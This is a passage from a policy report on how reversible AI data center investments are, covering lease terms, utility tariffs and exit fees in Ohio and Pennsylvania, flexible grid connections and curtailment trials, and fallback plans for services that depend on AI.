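If four more years of rent cost $10 billion, Meta would save nothing by leaving after year 8 and $4 billion by leaving after year 12. So Meta holds most of the risk at the early renewal dates, even though it doesn't have to renew. The venture's investors bear any loss above the cap, and after year 16 they bear the whole loss.

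The arrangement gives Meta more freedom if only its own plans change. Another company might then want the campus, which would keep its value up and leave Meta owing little or nothing. An industry-wide fall in demand or a law against large data centers would cost Meta much more, because either would reduce what anyone else would pay for the site.

Investors were paid for the risk they did take, earning roughly one percentage point more on the venture's bonds than on Meta's own long-term bonds, or about $270 million a year on $27 billion. Some of that premium is probably for the unusual structure rather than the short lease, so $270 million is a rough ceiling on the annual cost of this much flexibility.

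Meta's 15-year electricity contract with the utility Entergy is longer than its first lease. The contract covers three new gas plants, which could easily run for 30 years. Sadasivam reports that Meta also signed a deal to help fund seven gas plants and more than 200 miles of transmission lines. Meta would still have obligations to Entergy if it left Hyperion after four years. If it left after 15, Entergy's other customers could be left paying for plants with half their lives remaining.

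### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the area around Columbus, stopped signing up new data centers there in March 2023. Peak demand in central Ohio was about 4,000 MW. The company had already agreed to supply another 4,400 MW by 2030, about nine-tenths of it for data centers, and data centers had requested a further 30,000 MW. Central Ohio imports its electricity, so serving even part of this demand would require expensive high-voltage lines.

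In 2024 AEP Ohio proposed a separate tariff for data centers, and the parties to the case then backed two rival settlements. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) lists Amazon's data center business, Google and Microsoft among the supporters of one settlement. AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported the other, which the commission adopted in July 2025 with one change. Walmart (2025) later submitted the full order to Florida's regulator, which was considering a rate increase.

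| Term | Adopted | Technology companies' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data centers above 25 MW | Any new customer above 50 MW where the utility proves that the grid is short of capacity |
| Ramp period | Up to 4 years, at 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of full capacity | Up to 4 years, at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% |
| Contract after the ramp | 8 years | 8, 10 or 12 years |
| Highest minimum bill | 85% of contracted capacity | 85%, 80% or 75%, falling with contract length |
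| Early exit | After 5 full years, for 3 years of minimum charges | After year 5 for one year's fee, or after year 7 or 9 for nothing |
| Capacity a customer can hand over | 25% | 50% |

The minimum bill rises with the size of the site. A 50 MW data center pays for at least 36 MW, or 73% of its capacity, and a 100 MW one for at least 82.5 MW. The full 85% applies to sites of about 117 MW or more. The law firm Vorys puts the minimum under the previous tariff at 65%.

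A data center whose capacity charges at full size are $1 million a month would have a minimum bill of $850,000 a month, or $81.6 million over the eight years after the ramp. If it had a weak credit rating, it would have to provide either a parent guarantee or collateral, in cash or a letter of credit, worth half of its minimum charges. The collateral would be at least $40.8 million, before counting the ramp years. The commission's one change lets a financial sponsor meet this requirement if it also signs the contract.

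The exit fee for the same data center is three years of minimum charges, or $30.6 million. But the customer can't use this exit until five years after the ramp, when only three years of the contract remain, so leaving would cost about as much as staying connected and using no power. After that, a full three-year fee would exceed the remaining charges. The fee protects other customers well but gives the data center almost no financial reason to leave early.

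A developer that cancels a project before it opens, or delays it by more than a year, must also reimburse AEP Ohio for everything the utility has spent on the connection. Earlier in the process, the developer must control the land and pay up to $100,000 for a study of the connection.

Exit fees and any collateral that AEP Ohio keeps go back to its retail customers. Two suppliers to Ohio's rural cooperatives and town utilities objected that their own customers also help pay for the transmission lines but might get none of this money. The commission left that dispute for federal regulators. Existing data center customers are exempt from the new terms, according to AEP Ohio's guide for applicants, *data center tariff*, though a pending rate case could change that. The 4,000 MW of data centers that signed up before the tariff could therefore still leave on easier terms.

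### How 30 gigawatts became 5.6

Most of the 30,000 MW that developers originally requested disappeared once they had to pay. According to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, they paid for studies of 13,023 MW at 36 sites and then signed contracts for 5,642 MW. That is about 19% of the original request, which Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, compares to three times New York City's peak demand.

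AEP Ohio attributes the fall to the tariff. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) quotes the company as saying that speculative projects did not sign, "effectively filtering them out". Others think many of those projects were never likely to be built, and WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports critics' argument that AEP Ohio had overstated demand from the start. Both explanations could be right, because a developer looking for the cheapest site can ask several utilities for power but build only once, and an upfront fee makes it choose. Some serious developers may also have gone to places with easier terms, and the totals do not separate them from the speculators.

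Even paid studies poorly predicted what developers would sign. In September 2025 AEP, the utility's parent company, multiplied the 13.0 GW in studies by the 85% minimum and put 11.1 GW in its forecast (AEP, 2025). Developers signed contracts for about half that. A forecast that high can cost customers money before anything is built, because it influences how much generating capacity the grid operator buys. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* reports that critics of Ohio's forecasts make this complaint.

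The tariff has not stopped companies from planning very large sites. AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose by 22% to 84 GW in October 2026, mostly because of one 10.4 GW data center in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). By comparison, AEP Ohio's peak demand from all customers has been 8–10.5 GW in recent years. The data center project includes new high-voltage lines and about 10.2 GW of gas plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). A large-load tariff can show which customers are serious, but those customers may still commit to more fossil-fuel capacity than speculative ones would have built.

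### Pennsylvania's more flexible exit

In April 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission adopted a model tariff as guidance for the state's utilities. The tariff, set out in *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), covers any new customer above 50 MW, or a group of nearby customers above 100 MW. The minimum bill is 80%, and contracts last at least five years after a ramp of three to five years. A utility can require a longer contract if it needs one to recover its investment.

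The main difference from Ohio is that customers pay for much of the new equipment at the start. They must pay for any line or substation the utility would not have needed without them, even if others later benefit from it. They also provide collateral for these costs, and the utility returns it in stages as construction finishes and the site starts using power. In Ohio, the collateral depends on future bills.

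After five years or the initial contract term, whichever is longer, a customer can give up 20% of its capacity without a fee. For a larger cut, it pays either the part of the utility's investment that the customer's payments have not yet covered or the remaining minimum charges on the capacity above that 20%, whichever is greater. The utility must make reasonable efforts to find another user and reduce the fee if it succeeds.

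Suppose the data center with $1 million a month in capacity charges left two years before its contract ended. Its minimum bill would be $800,000 a month. The 20% allowance would reduce that to $640,000 a month, or about $15.4 million over the two years. If the utility found a new customer for half of the capacity, the fee might fall to about $7.7 million.

The weakness is that a customer must give 48 months' notice before leaving. If it replaces its chips every five years and wants to leave at the end of a cycle, it has to decide about a year after buying them, before it knows much about demand for the next set. A 12-month notice period would fit the replacement cycle better, but it would give the utility less time to find another customer.

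In January 2025, Georgia's regulator instead let Georgia Power set minimum bills and longer contracts for new customers above 100 MW, and required the company to file each contract within 30 days. That makes it easier to fit the terms to a particular site, but a customer can't see in advance what leaving will cost.

### When switching off saves little

A minimum bill protects other customers by making the data center pay whether it runs or not, which also weakens the case for closing it. At an 85% minimum, switching off saves the cost of the energy but only $150,000 of a $1 million monthly capacity charge.

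Suppose that energy costs another $4 million a month, and the data center earns $4.5 million after its other running costs. It then loses $500,000 a month by staying open. The owner would do better to close if there were no minimum bill, but the minimum bill means closing would cost $850,000 a month, so the owner keeps the data center running at a loss. Because the owner owes the minimum bill either way, that part of the running cost is more like a sunk cost.

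For a large AI site, though, the effect is probably small. An expert for the data center companies calculated that a 60% minimum on 6,407 MW in Ohio would raise about $2.1 billion over eight years, after discounting. That implies a full capacity charge of roughly $70,000–100,000 per MW a year, depending on the discount rate, or up to $100 million for a gigawatt. In Epoch AI's model, a site that size costs $8.5 billion a year. A charge of about 1% of that is too small to make its owner buy another $30 billion of hardware. It could matter more to an owner who runs old chips until their revenue no longer covers their electricity, which costs about $600 million a year in the same model.

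The effect would be larger in states where utilities also build power plants, because the minimum bill there has to cover the plants too, whereas AEP Ohio's tariff mainly protects investment in lines.

The same calculation came up in the argument over how high Ohio's minimum should be. The expert noted that a new high-voltage line would cost customers only $1.2 billion over 40 years in present value, so a 60% minimum would more than pay for it. AEP Ohio replied that it might need three lines. If each cost the same, they would total $3.6 billion, while an 85% minimum would raise only about $3 billion in eight years. The right percentage therefore depends on how much the utility has to build, so it may differ between sites.

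### Prepayment, declining fees and resale

Suppose a utility spends $60 million on lines for one data center and expects to recover the money evenly over 12 years. The utility could protect its other customers in several ways, which would affect the data center's decision to leave differently.

| Terms | Payment on leaving after year 4 ($ million) | After year 8 ($ million) | Remaining risk to other customers |
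|---|---:|---:|---|
| Data center pays for the lines in advance | 0 | 0 | Higher building costs than expected |
| Declining exit fee | 40 | 20 | Owner goes bankrupt and collateral is too small |
| Declining fee, with half the capacity resold | 20 | 10 | New user also fails |

Paying in advance interferes least with a later decision to close, because the company owes nothing more. It also protects other customers best. But the company needs $60 million before it has earned anything, which is easy for Google and hard for a new competitor.

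A declining exit fee spreads out the cost. It also gives the owner a small reason to wait, since each extra year of operation reduces the fee by $5 million. A fixed fee like Ohio's is worse for reversibility, because it doesn't fall as the utility recovers its money.

The right to resell capacity rewards an owner for leaving promptly. Ohio lets a customer transfer only a quarter of its capacity, and only to another data center, which may pay no more than the cost of the transfer. The commission reasonably feared that a 50% limit could create an illegal market in grid capacity, since speculators could reserve capacity just to sell it. A utility could avoid this problem by taking the capacity back, finding the new user itself and reducing the exit fee, as in Pennsylvania.

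Resale would be least reliable if AI companies across a region were closing sites, because many owners would need buyers and few companies would want more capacity. When another data center takes over the capacity, the first owner is freed from its commitment, but the region uses as much power as before. The public would benefit more if factories, homes or electric bus depots could take over the capacity too.

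The best terms for reversibility would probably have the owner pay in advance for equipment that serves only its site. For shared lines, the owner would pay an exit fee that falls the longer it stays, with a refund when the utility finds another use for the lines. These terms would protect other customers well.

### Contracts that anticipate new laws

Restrictions on data centers became more likely after the November 2026 midterm elections. The energy data firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (reported in Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, expects pauses in some of the largest markets but not an end to the boom.

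The 191 GW measures exposure, not expected cancellations. Many of these projects may never have gone ahead anyway. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Vistra, a power company, has blamed developers' speculation for inflated requests to connect to the grid. If planned projects shrank as much as Ohio's requests did, only about 36 GW of the 191 GW would reach a signed power contract.

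There is still time to change the terms for many planned data centers. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the 20 leading states in 2027 is already under construction. They expect another 62.2 GW nationally in 2028, and construction has not started on most of it.

A change-of-law clause determines who bears the loss if a new law makes a contract more expensive or impossible to carry out. Suppose a tenant has a 15-year lease at $100 million a year, and the government closes the site after year 5. If the tenant must keep paying, it owes $1 billion for a building it can't use. If the clause lets it leave, the landlord and its lenders lose that income. The clause can make both sides consider the risk before they build, but whoever bears the loss will still have a reason to fight the law.

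Governments have more influence over their own contracts, such as tax agreements, land sales and supply deals with public utilities. They could include a clause that rules out compensation for restrictions a careful investor should expect, including tighter limits on gas turbines, temporary power cuts and the end of a time-limited permit. The clause should list these restrictions, because a vague reference to "foreseeable" laws would be open to dispute. It should still allow compensation if officials unfairly single out one company. Owners of new Dutch coal plants lost in court partly because they could have foreseen stricter climate rules. After the 2026 elections, data center investors would also find it hard to say they had no warning.

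Such a clause binds only the parties that sign it. A foreign lender or shareholder might still have rights under an investment treaty, and a later government could choose to pay anyway.

### Why lenders and developers object

Lenders dislike break dates because they lend against guaranteed rent. At 6% interest, 15 years of rent at $100 million a year could repay a loan of about $970 million. If the tenant can leave after five years without paying a fee, the guaranteed rent supports a loan of only about $420 million. The landlord would have to raise the other $550 million from investors who want a higher return, so it would charge more rent.

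The landlord can still get the larger loan if the tenant agrees to a break fee. After five years the landlord would still owe about $740 million, so the lender might ask the tenant to pay that much to leave. But the remaining ten years of rent would be worth the same amount, so the tenant would save nothing by leaving. As with Ohio's exit fee, a break clause makes leaving cheaper only if someone other than the tenant accepts part of the loss.

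Developers object that long commitments force them to predict too much. In the Ohio case, Amazon's data center business said that designs change over ten years or more, that cooling needs vary with the weather, and that sites usually draw less power than the worst case they plan for. A high minimum bill makes developers pay for that safety margin. AEP Ohio answered that it must have available the full amount of power a customer reserves. The Ohio Energy Group, which supported the adopted settlement, argued that data centers that forecast their needs accurately would pay the same as under the existing tariff, and the commission agreed.

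Opponents also noted that AEP Ohio knew of no customer above 25 MW that had gone bankrupt in the previous ten years. That is weak evidence about an industry where many of the largest projects are new and some of the companies behind them have never made a profit. But collateral requirements do favor companies that are already rich, so a strict rule could reduce the risk to electricity customers while leaving fewer companies in control of AI computing.

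Manufacturers raised a different concern, about the utility's own interests. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association points out in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that AEP had told investors that contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. The association's expert had warned that the tariff could add several billion dollars to customers' costs. If a guaranteed income encourages a utility to build more lines than it needs, customers could have to pay for those lines after the data center's contract expires. Regulators therefore need to check what the utility plans to build as well as who has promised to pay for it.

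A compromise lease could let the tenant leave every five years, when the chips are due for replacement, for a fee equal to half of the landlord's unpaid loan. In the example, a tenant leaving after year 5 would pay $370 million instead of another ten years of rent worth $740 million. The landlord would borrow less at the start and charge more rent to cover its share of the risk. A tenant that expects to replace its chips several times may reasonably decide that the option to leave isn't worth the higher rent.

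## Grid connections that let data centers be turned down

Exit fees determine who pays for a power line or plant that a data center no longer needs. A utility can sometimes avoid building the line or plant if the data center agrees to use less electricity when the grid is short of power.

Grids store very little electricity, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the plants' generators slow down slightly, and automatic controls respond by raising output. If that isn't enough, the grid operator calls on reserve plants and on customers who have agreed to cut their use. As a last resort, it cuts power to some areas to prevent a wider blackout.

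Grid planners build for the highest demand they expect, with enough spare capacity that losing any single plant or line doesn't cause a blackout. Much of this equipment is little used for most of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), found that average demand was only 53% of the peak in 22 areas that cover 95% of peak US demand.

An interruptible customer accepts occasional cuts, usually in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW, and existing customers use all of it on the hottest afternoon of the year. New data centers that always need 10 GW would force utilities to build 10 GW of plants, even if the grid is that short for only a few dozen hours a year. If the data centers accept curtailment, the existing plants are enough:

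| Existing demand (GW) | Room left (GW) | Cut by the data centers (GW) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 85 | 15 | 0 |
| 92 | 8 | 2 |
| 97 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

### How much new load US grids could take

Norris and colleagues did this calculation with hourly demand records from 2016 to 2024. They treated each area's highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most it could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted the electricity above the limit, which the load would have to cut. They adjusted the load's size until the average yearly cut reached a chosen share of the electricity the load could have used.

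| Share of the new load's yearly electricity cut | New load (GW) | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut above 25% | Hours with a cut above 50% | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 35 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 71 | 22 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 142 | 43 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 721 | 204 | 4.5 |

A site that gives up 0.25% of its electricity over a year loses the equivalent of 22 hours of full operation. Spread over 85 hours, the cuts average about a quarter of the site's load. But they are deepest when the grid is under the most strain. When existing customers alone reach the limit, the new data centers have to stop drawing from the grid altogether.

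Some summaries of the potential are therefore too optimistic. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) say in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that cutting use by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of data centers. In the Duke figures for 98 GW, a 25% cut would be too small in 71 of the 177 hours. In those hours, the sites would need batteries, generators or much deeper cuts.

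The study also leaves out transmission. A data center can help its region stay below peak demand and still overload the only line to its own county. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results do not accurately estimate how much load the system can take. But they also left out the plants that utilities keep in reserve beyond what past peaks required, so they may have underestimated the spare generating capacity in some areas.

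Grids can also run short when demand is well below its yearly peak. EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026) describes a shortage in October 2026 on the grid run by PJM, which covers Washington, D.C., and parts of 13 states. Unusually warm weather arrived while many plants were closed for maintenance, and PJM asked participating customers to cut their use on two days. Even after some plants returned, more than 61,000 MW was offline that week. The Duke method applies the summer limit to October, so it would miss a shortage like this. PJM says that data centers, whose demand changes little with the weather, are also shrinking the periods of low demand in which it can schedule maintenance.

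Also, once one data center uses some of the spare capacity, others can't. AEP alone had contracts for 84 GW of large loads by October 2026, not far below the 98 GW that Duke found for almost the whole country. Flexible connections could delay a lot of construction, but they could not make room for every planned data center.

### From the signal to full power

Under a flexible connection, the utility or grid operator signals a data center to cut its power use. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the signal specifies how far to cut, when to start, how long to hold the cut and how quickly to change power use. Some signals come with several minutes' notice and others with none.

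Software then selects which computing jobs to slow down. In a trial in Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues sorted jobs into four groups by how much delay users would accept. Jobs in one group could not be slowed, while those in the other three could run up to 10%, 25% or 50% slower than normal over three to six hours.

The software can save power in several ways. It can lower the chips' power limits, which slows them only slightly at first but more as the limits fall. It can give a job fewer chips, or save its progress and pause it. It can also send users' requests to a data center in another region. If these measures are not enough, the site can run on batteries or its own generators, which reduces the power it draws from the grid without reducing computing.

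Data centers have to reduce their demand in a controlled way, because a sudden fall in demand can destabilize a grid, as a sudden rise can. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026, data centers took 3 GW of load off PJM's grid within seconds. A similar event in 2024 had led to an investigation, and Savalia expects mandatory rules for staying connected through brief disturbances. Protective equipment often switches data centers to backup power when the voltage dips, so a site can disconnect quickly without helping the grid operator.

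If every site restarted its paused jobs at once when returning to full power, the combined demand could create a new peak. In Phoenix, the utilities required the machines to ramp up over 15 minutes and stay below their earlier power level.

A contract also needs a penalty for sites that don't cut their power use when asked. In Epoch AI's cost model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $1,200 for each MWh it uses, including only about $85 for electricity. An owner who breaks even would therefore lose roughly $1,100 for each MWh given up, after saving on electricity, unless the work could be done later. A penalty of $500 per MWh might persuade the owner to delay training jobs but not to turn away paying users, so a grid operator has good reason to want the ability to cut the site's power itself as well as a fine.

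### What field trials have shown

Emerald AI, a company that sells software for controlling data centers' power use, has tested it with utilities, chip maker Nvidia and cloud companies.

| Place | Equipment | Cut | Duration | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 chips | 25% | 3 hours | Every job stayed within its permitted slowdown |
| London | 96 newer chips using 130 kW | 10–40% | 2–10 hours | Priority jobs kept nearly full speed; others waited |
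| Virginia and Illinois | Two groups of 80 chips, each using 60 kW | Lower power limits in Virginia | 3 hours | 10% of requests moved to Illinois |

The London trial was the most demanding. Over five days, Britain's National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research group, sent 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, and the machines met all of them. In one test, based on a 2019 lightning strike, the machines cut their power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. The software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish, whereas in Phoenix the researchers had measured each job beforehand.

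These results are good evidence that groups of AI chips can cut their power use quickly and hold the cut for hours, but weaker evidence that whole campuses can. A one-gigawatt site would draw about 7,700 times as much power as the London cluster, and its operator would also have to coordinate cooling systems and many customers. Emerald AI's staff also wrote most of both papers, although the utilities set the main tests.

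The type of work a site does matters as much as its size. The Phoenix trial did not slow jobs that answered users in real time, which took up 0% to 44% of the machines, depending on the mix. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that answering users accounts for 60% of an AI model's yearly electricity and training for 30%. A site that mostly answers users would have less work to pause and would have to move more of its work elsewhere.

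In the Virginia test, which used simulated requests, moving work to Illinois delayed the start of replies in Virginia by only about 0.03 seconds. The Illinois machines used an extra 3.1 kW. Another site can help only if it has spare chips and its grid has spare power, so this approach would fail in a heat wave that covers both regions.

The main attraction for owners is speed. Norris and colleagues report that some utilities have quoted waits of seven to ten years for a connection. Suppose a site would earn $9.5 billion a year in revenue and $1 billion in profit. Losing 0.25% of its output would cost about $24 million a year, while waiting two years for an uninterruptible connection would cost $2 billion in profit.

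Large companies are now making offers on this scale. Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, announced that Google has put 1 GW of demand response (paid or agreed cuts in power use) into long-term contracts with several utilities. Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, reports that OpenAI promised in November that the US campuses it develops itself would use less power during emergencies. OpenAI's head of energy policy told Geman that a year earlier a rival had still been defending "five nines", the idea that a data center must be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

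### The rules in late 2026

Texas has made some cuts in power use compulsory. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment or procedures that allow the utility to cut them off when ERCOT, the operator of most of the state's grid, has to order blackouts. Critical customers, such as some natural gas facilities, are exempt. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell large sites with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their use. The law also creates a paid program in which large customers compete to offer cuts before an expected emergency.

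In Texas, paying for cuts in electricity use has worked with Bitcoin miners, whose machines can stop at almost any time. Norris and colleagues cite a miner that earned more in one month from reducing its electricity use than from mining. AI companies with customers waiting for answers will probably want more money, or an earlier grid connection, to agree to similar cuts.

Elsewhere, it is less clear who can order a data center to cut its power use. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, while the states regulate retail sales. RTO Insider reports that PJM's board planned to make large new customers either provide their own generating capacity or accept cuts on request. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9, saying it intruded on states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection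 plan*). A permitting bill in the US Senate would explicitly let states require data centers to limit their use as a condition of service.

FERC has had more success with voluntary terms. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer three new services for data centers located beside power plants (Mondaq, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*). In June 2026 it set some of their rates and conditions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing* (2026). The table compares these services with others. "Non-firm" means that the operator can cut power to these customers before customers with ordinary service.

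| Rule or service | Who it covers | Possible cuts | How long they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New customers of 75 MW or more | Disconnection during ordered blackouts | No end date |
| PJM interim non-firm service | Data centers beside power plants | Interruption when the grid is short | Until grid upgrades are finished |
| PJM firm contract demand | Data centers beside power plants | Penalty for drawing more than the reserved amount | As long as the customer uses the service |
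| PJM non-firm contract demand | Data centers beside power plants | Power only when available | As long as the customer uses the service |
| Southwest Power Pool conditional service | Large new customers | Non-firm service | Up to seven years, during grid upgrades |
| Georgia Power's agreement with OpenAI | One campus | Up to 1,000 of 3,200 MW | 25 years |

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has a study process intended to support connection decisions within 90 days, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

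On June 18, FERC ordered all six regional operators it oversees to justify or change how they connect large customers. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* says they must consider services for customers who can cut their use, including temporary service during upgrades. Howland's (2026) *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* reports that the major operators submitted their proposals in November. PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Others focused on flexibility, customers providing their own capacity, and clearer costs. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* notes that the June orders set no national standard and don't cover utilities outside the regional operators' territory, such as Georgia Power.

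### What a flexible connection keeps from being built

A gas plant built to meet peak demand could keep running for decades after the data center that justified it has closed. A flexible connection can prevent this lock-in by removing the need for the plant. It also reduces the costs that exit fees and minimum bills have to cover.

But many of the new services only postpone construction. PJM's interim service ends when the grid upgrades are finished, and the Southwest Power Pool offers its conditional service while it builds them. The data center connects sooner, but the region still gets the long-lived lines. A permanent non-firm service would do more for reversibility because it could make some upgrades unnecessary.

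Temporary service could still give planners time to learn. Within seven years, the owner of a data center with five-year chips must decide whether to buy a second set. A utility could delay the most expensive upgrades until the owner orders those chips, and cancel the upgrades if the owner decides not to. This would work only for upgrades that the utility can build fairly quickly, and the owner would have to accept power cuts for longer.

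Flexible connections also make existing plants run more. The Duke study found room for new data centers because plants are underused outside peak hours, and some of the least-used plants burn coal or gas. At the emission rates Rhoden used, supplying a one-gigawatt site from hard coal plants would emit about 6.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year, more than twice as much as from gas. The extra sales would also give the owners of old plants a reason to keep them open, so a flexible connection can avoid a new gas plant but delay the closure of an old coal plant.

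### Why turning down is not closing down

Georgia Power can cut its supply to OpenAI's campus in Effingham County, Georgia, by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, almost a third of the 3,200 MW the site will need. But the agreement lasts 25 years, long enough to go through five sets of chips. WSB-TV reports that OpenAI is paying for the infrastructure. This protects other customers from the cost, but it also gives OpenAI a large investment to recover.

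The ability to cut power use for a few hours does not make a site's customers less dependent on it. In London, the low-priority jobs waited until the cut was over. If the site had closed, someone would have had to move or abandon both those jobs and the priority jobs that never slowed down. Even at the 1% level in the Duke study, data centers would use 99% of the electricity they would otherwise use.

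Flexible grid connections may make AI infrastructure as a whole harder to reverse, because they allow more data centers to open. A county that might have rejected a data center over the risk of blackouts could accept one that promises to cut its power use. That may be a good decision for the county, but it adds another site that would be hard to close later.

A tested way to reduce power use would still help somewhat in closing a data center. The operator could turn the site down in stages, rather than all at once, and see which customers had trouble. It could also tell which work its users consider urgent from the groups into which computing jobs are sorted for scheduling.

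### When flexibility comes from a gas plant

Norris and colleagues count a switch to on-site generators as curtailment, because the site takes less power from the grid. The US government has used this approach in emergencies. During a heat wave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centers on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). PJM also obtained emergency powers that could curb some data centers' power use (Betz, 2026, *Extreme heat drives record demand threat*). PJM had similar authority over backup generators during the October shortage but did not use it.

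Occasional use of generators adds little CO2, although diesel exhaust can still harm people nearby. At the 0.25% level, a one-gigawatt site would need about 18,000 MWh a year from its own generators. Gas generators would emit roughly 6,000 tonnes of CO2 to produce that, compared with 2.5 million tonnes if gas supplied the site all year.

The danger is that an owner who has paid for a backup gas plant will have a reason to run it all year. Suppose its fuel and upkeep cost $40 per MWh and grid electricity costs $85. The owner saves $45 on every MWh the plant produces, so the backup becomes the main supply. A plant with a suitable grid connection could also keep running after the data center closes.

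Ireland's rules carry this risk. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator had effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, allowed connections again on stricter terms. New data centers must provide generation or batteries on or near the site to match all the power they request, and this equipment must take part in the electricity market. Within six years, they must also meet 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable power from Ireland.

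The Irish policy protects households from shortages better than a promise to pause computing would. But a developer that needs reliable power for days at a time may choose gas over batteries, and the renewable requirement does not oblige the developer to close the gas plant when the data center shuts. Because the plant already sells electricity into the market, it would be easier to keep running without the data center.

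Batteries are better for reversibility, at least for short cuts, because the owner could later move or sell them. Supplying a one-gigawatt site for 1.7 hours, the average length of a cut at the 0.25% level, would take about 1,700 MWh of storage. At an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, that would be about $425 million, or 1% of the cost of the campus. Batteries of that size would not last through a long shortage, though. Covering even a 40% cut for ten hours, the longest in the London trial, would take 4,000 MWh and cost $1 billion, so owners will be tempted to install enough batteries for the short cuts and a gas plant for the rest.

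## Keeping essential services able to run without AI

A data center can cut its power use for a few hours by delaying some jobs and sending others elsewhere, but a hospital that loses its AI service altogether needs another way to treat its patients. Grid operators have long experience keeping service running through failures, because power equipment often fails and customers can't wait for repairs. Other organizations can copy many of their rules.

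### Four rules from the grid

Under the N-1 rule, a power grid must keep running after the loss of any one plant or line. A hospital meets the same standard if staff can still read urgent scans when the AI service is down. A second AI service helps only if it doesn't share a weak point with the first. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

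Grid operators also isolate faults so that they don't spread. On April 28, 2025, power plants in Spain disconnected one after another, and all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. Automatic equipment separated the two countries from the wider grid in time to keep the failure from spreading. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, an investigation summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Similarly, if a bank's fraud-checking model failed, the bank could keep card payments running by switching to fixed spending limits.

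When power is short, operators disconnect customers in a planned order. The EU's emergency grid rules, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196*, require each operator to list high-priority users and set special terms for disconnecting and reconnecting them.

The same regulation requires each operator to have a backup control room in a separate place, to be able to move there within three hours, and to practice the move every year. Owners of power plants that provide "black start", the ability to start up without electricity from the grid, must test it at least every three years. Backups can fail even when they are tested, and untested ones would probably do worse. Heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some black-start units failed to start during the 2025 blackout and that some areas waited up to 16 hours for power.

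| Grid rule | Hospital | Bank | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the loss of one component | Doctors on call to read urgent scans | Fixed rules for approving payments | Clerks who can decide claims |
| Isolate faults | Scheduling errors can't change prescriptions | Fraud model can't close accounts by itself | A faulty model can't reopen old decisions |
| Rank what to disconnect | Emergencies before routine screening | Wages and card payments before new loans | People with no income before routine reviews |
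| Rehearse restart | Run a ward on paper, then enter the records | Match payments made during the outage | Process a day's claims by hand |

The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, so it gives little protection when several things go wrong together. Investigators found that the Iberian blackout, for example, had no single cause. An AI system can also keep running while making mistakes. A grid operator sees at once when the frequency drops, but a claims model could wrongly reject people for weeks before anyone noticed. An office therefore needs to check a random sample of decisions by hand and decide in advance what error rate would make it stop using the model.

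### Fallback capacity

Fallback capacity is the share of normal work an organization can still do when its AI service is off. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and handles them all with AI, but could handle only 300 without it. Its fallback capacity is 30%. A five-day outage would leave 3,500 cases waiting, 700 for each day.

When the service returns, the office still receives 1,000 new cases a day. If it can process 1,200, it has 200 spare cases a day for the backlog:

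**days to recover = days of outage × (normal work − work possible without AI) ÷ spare capacity**

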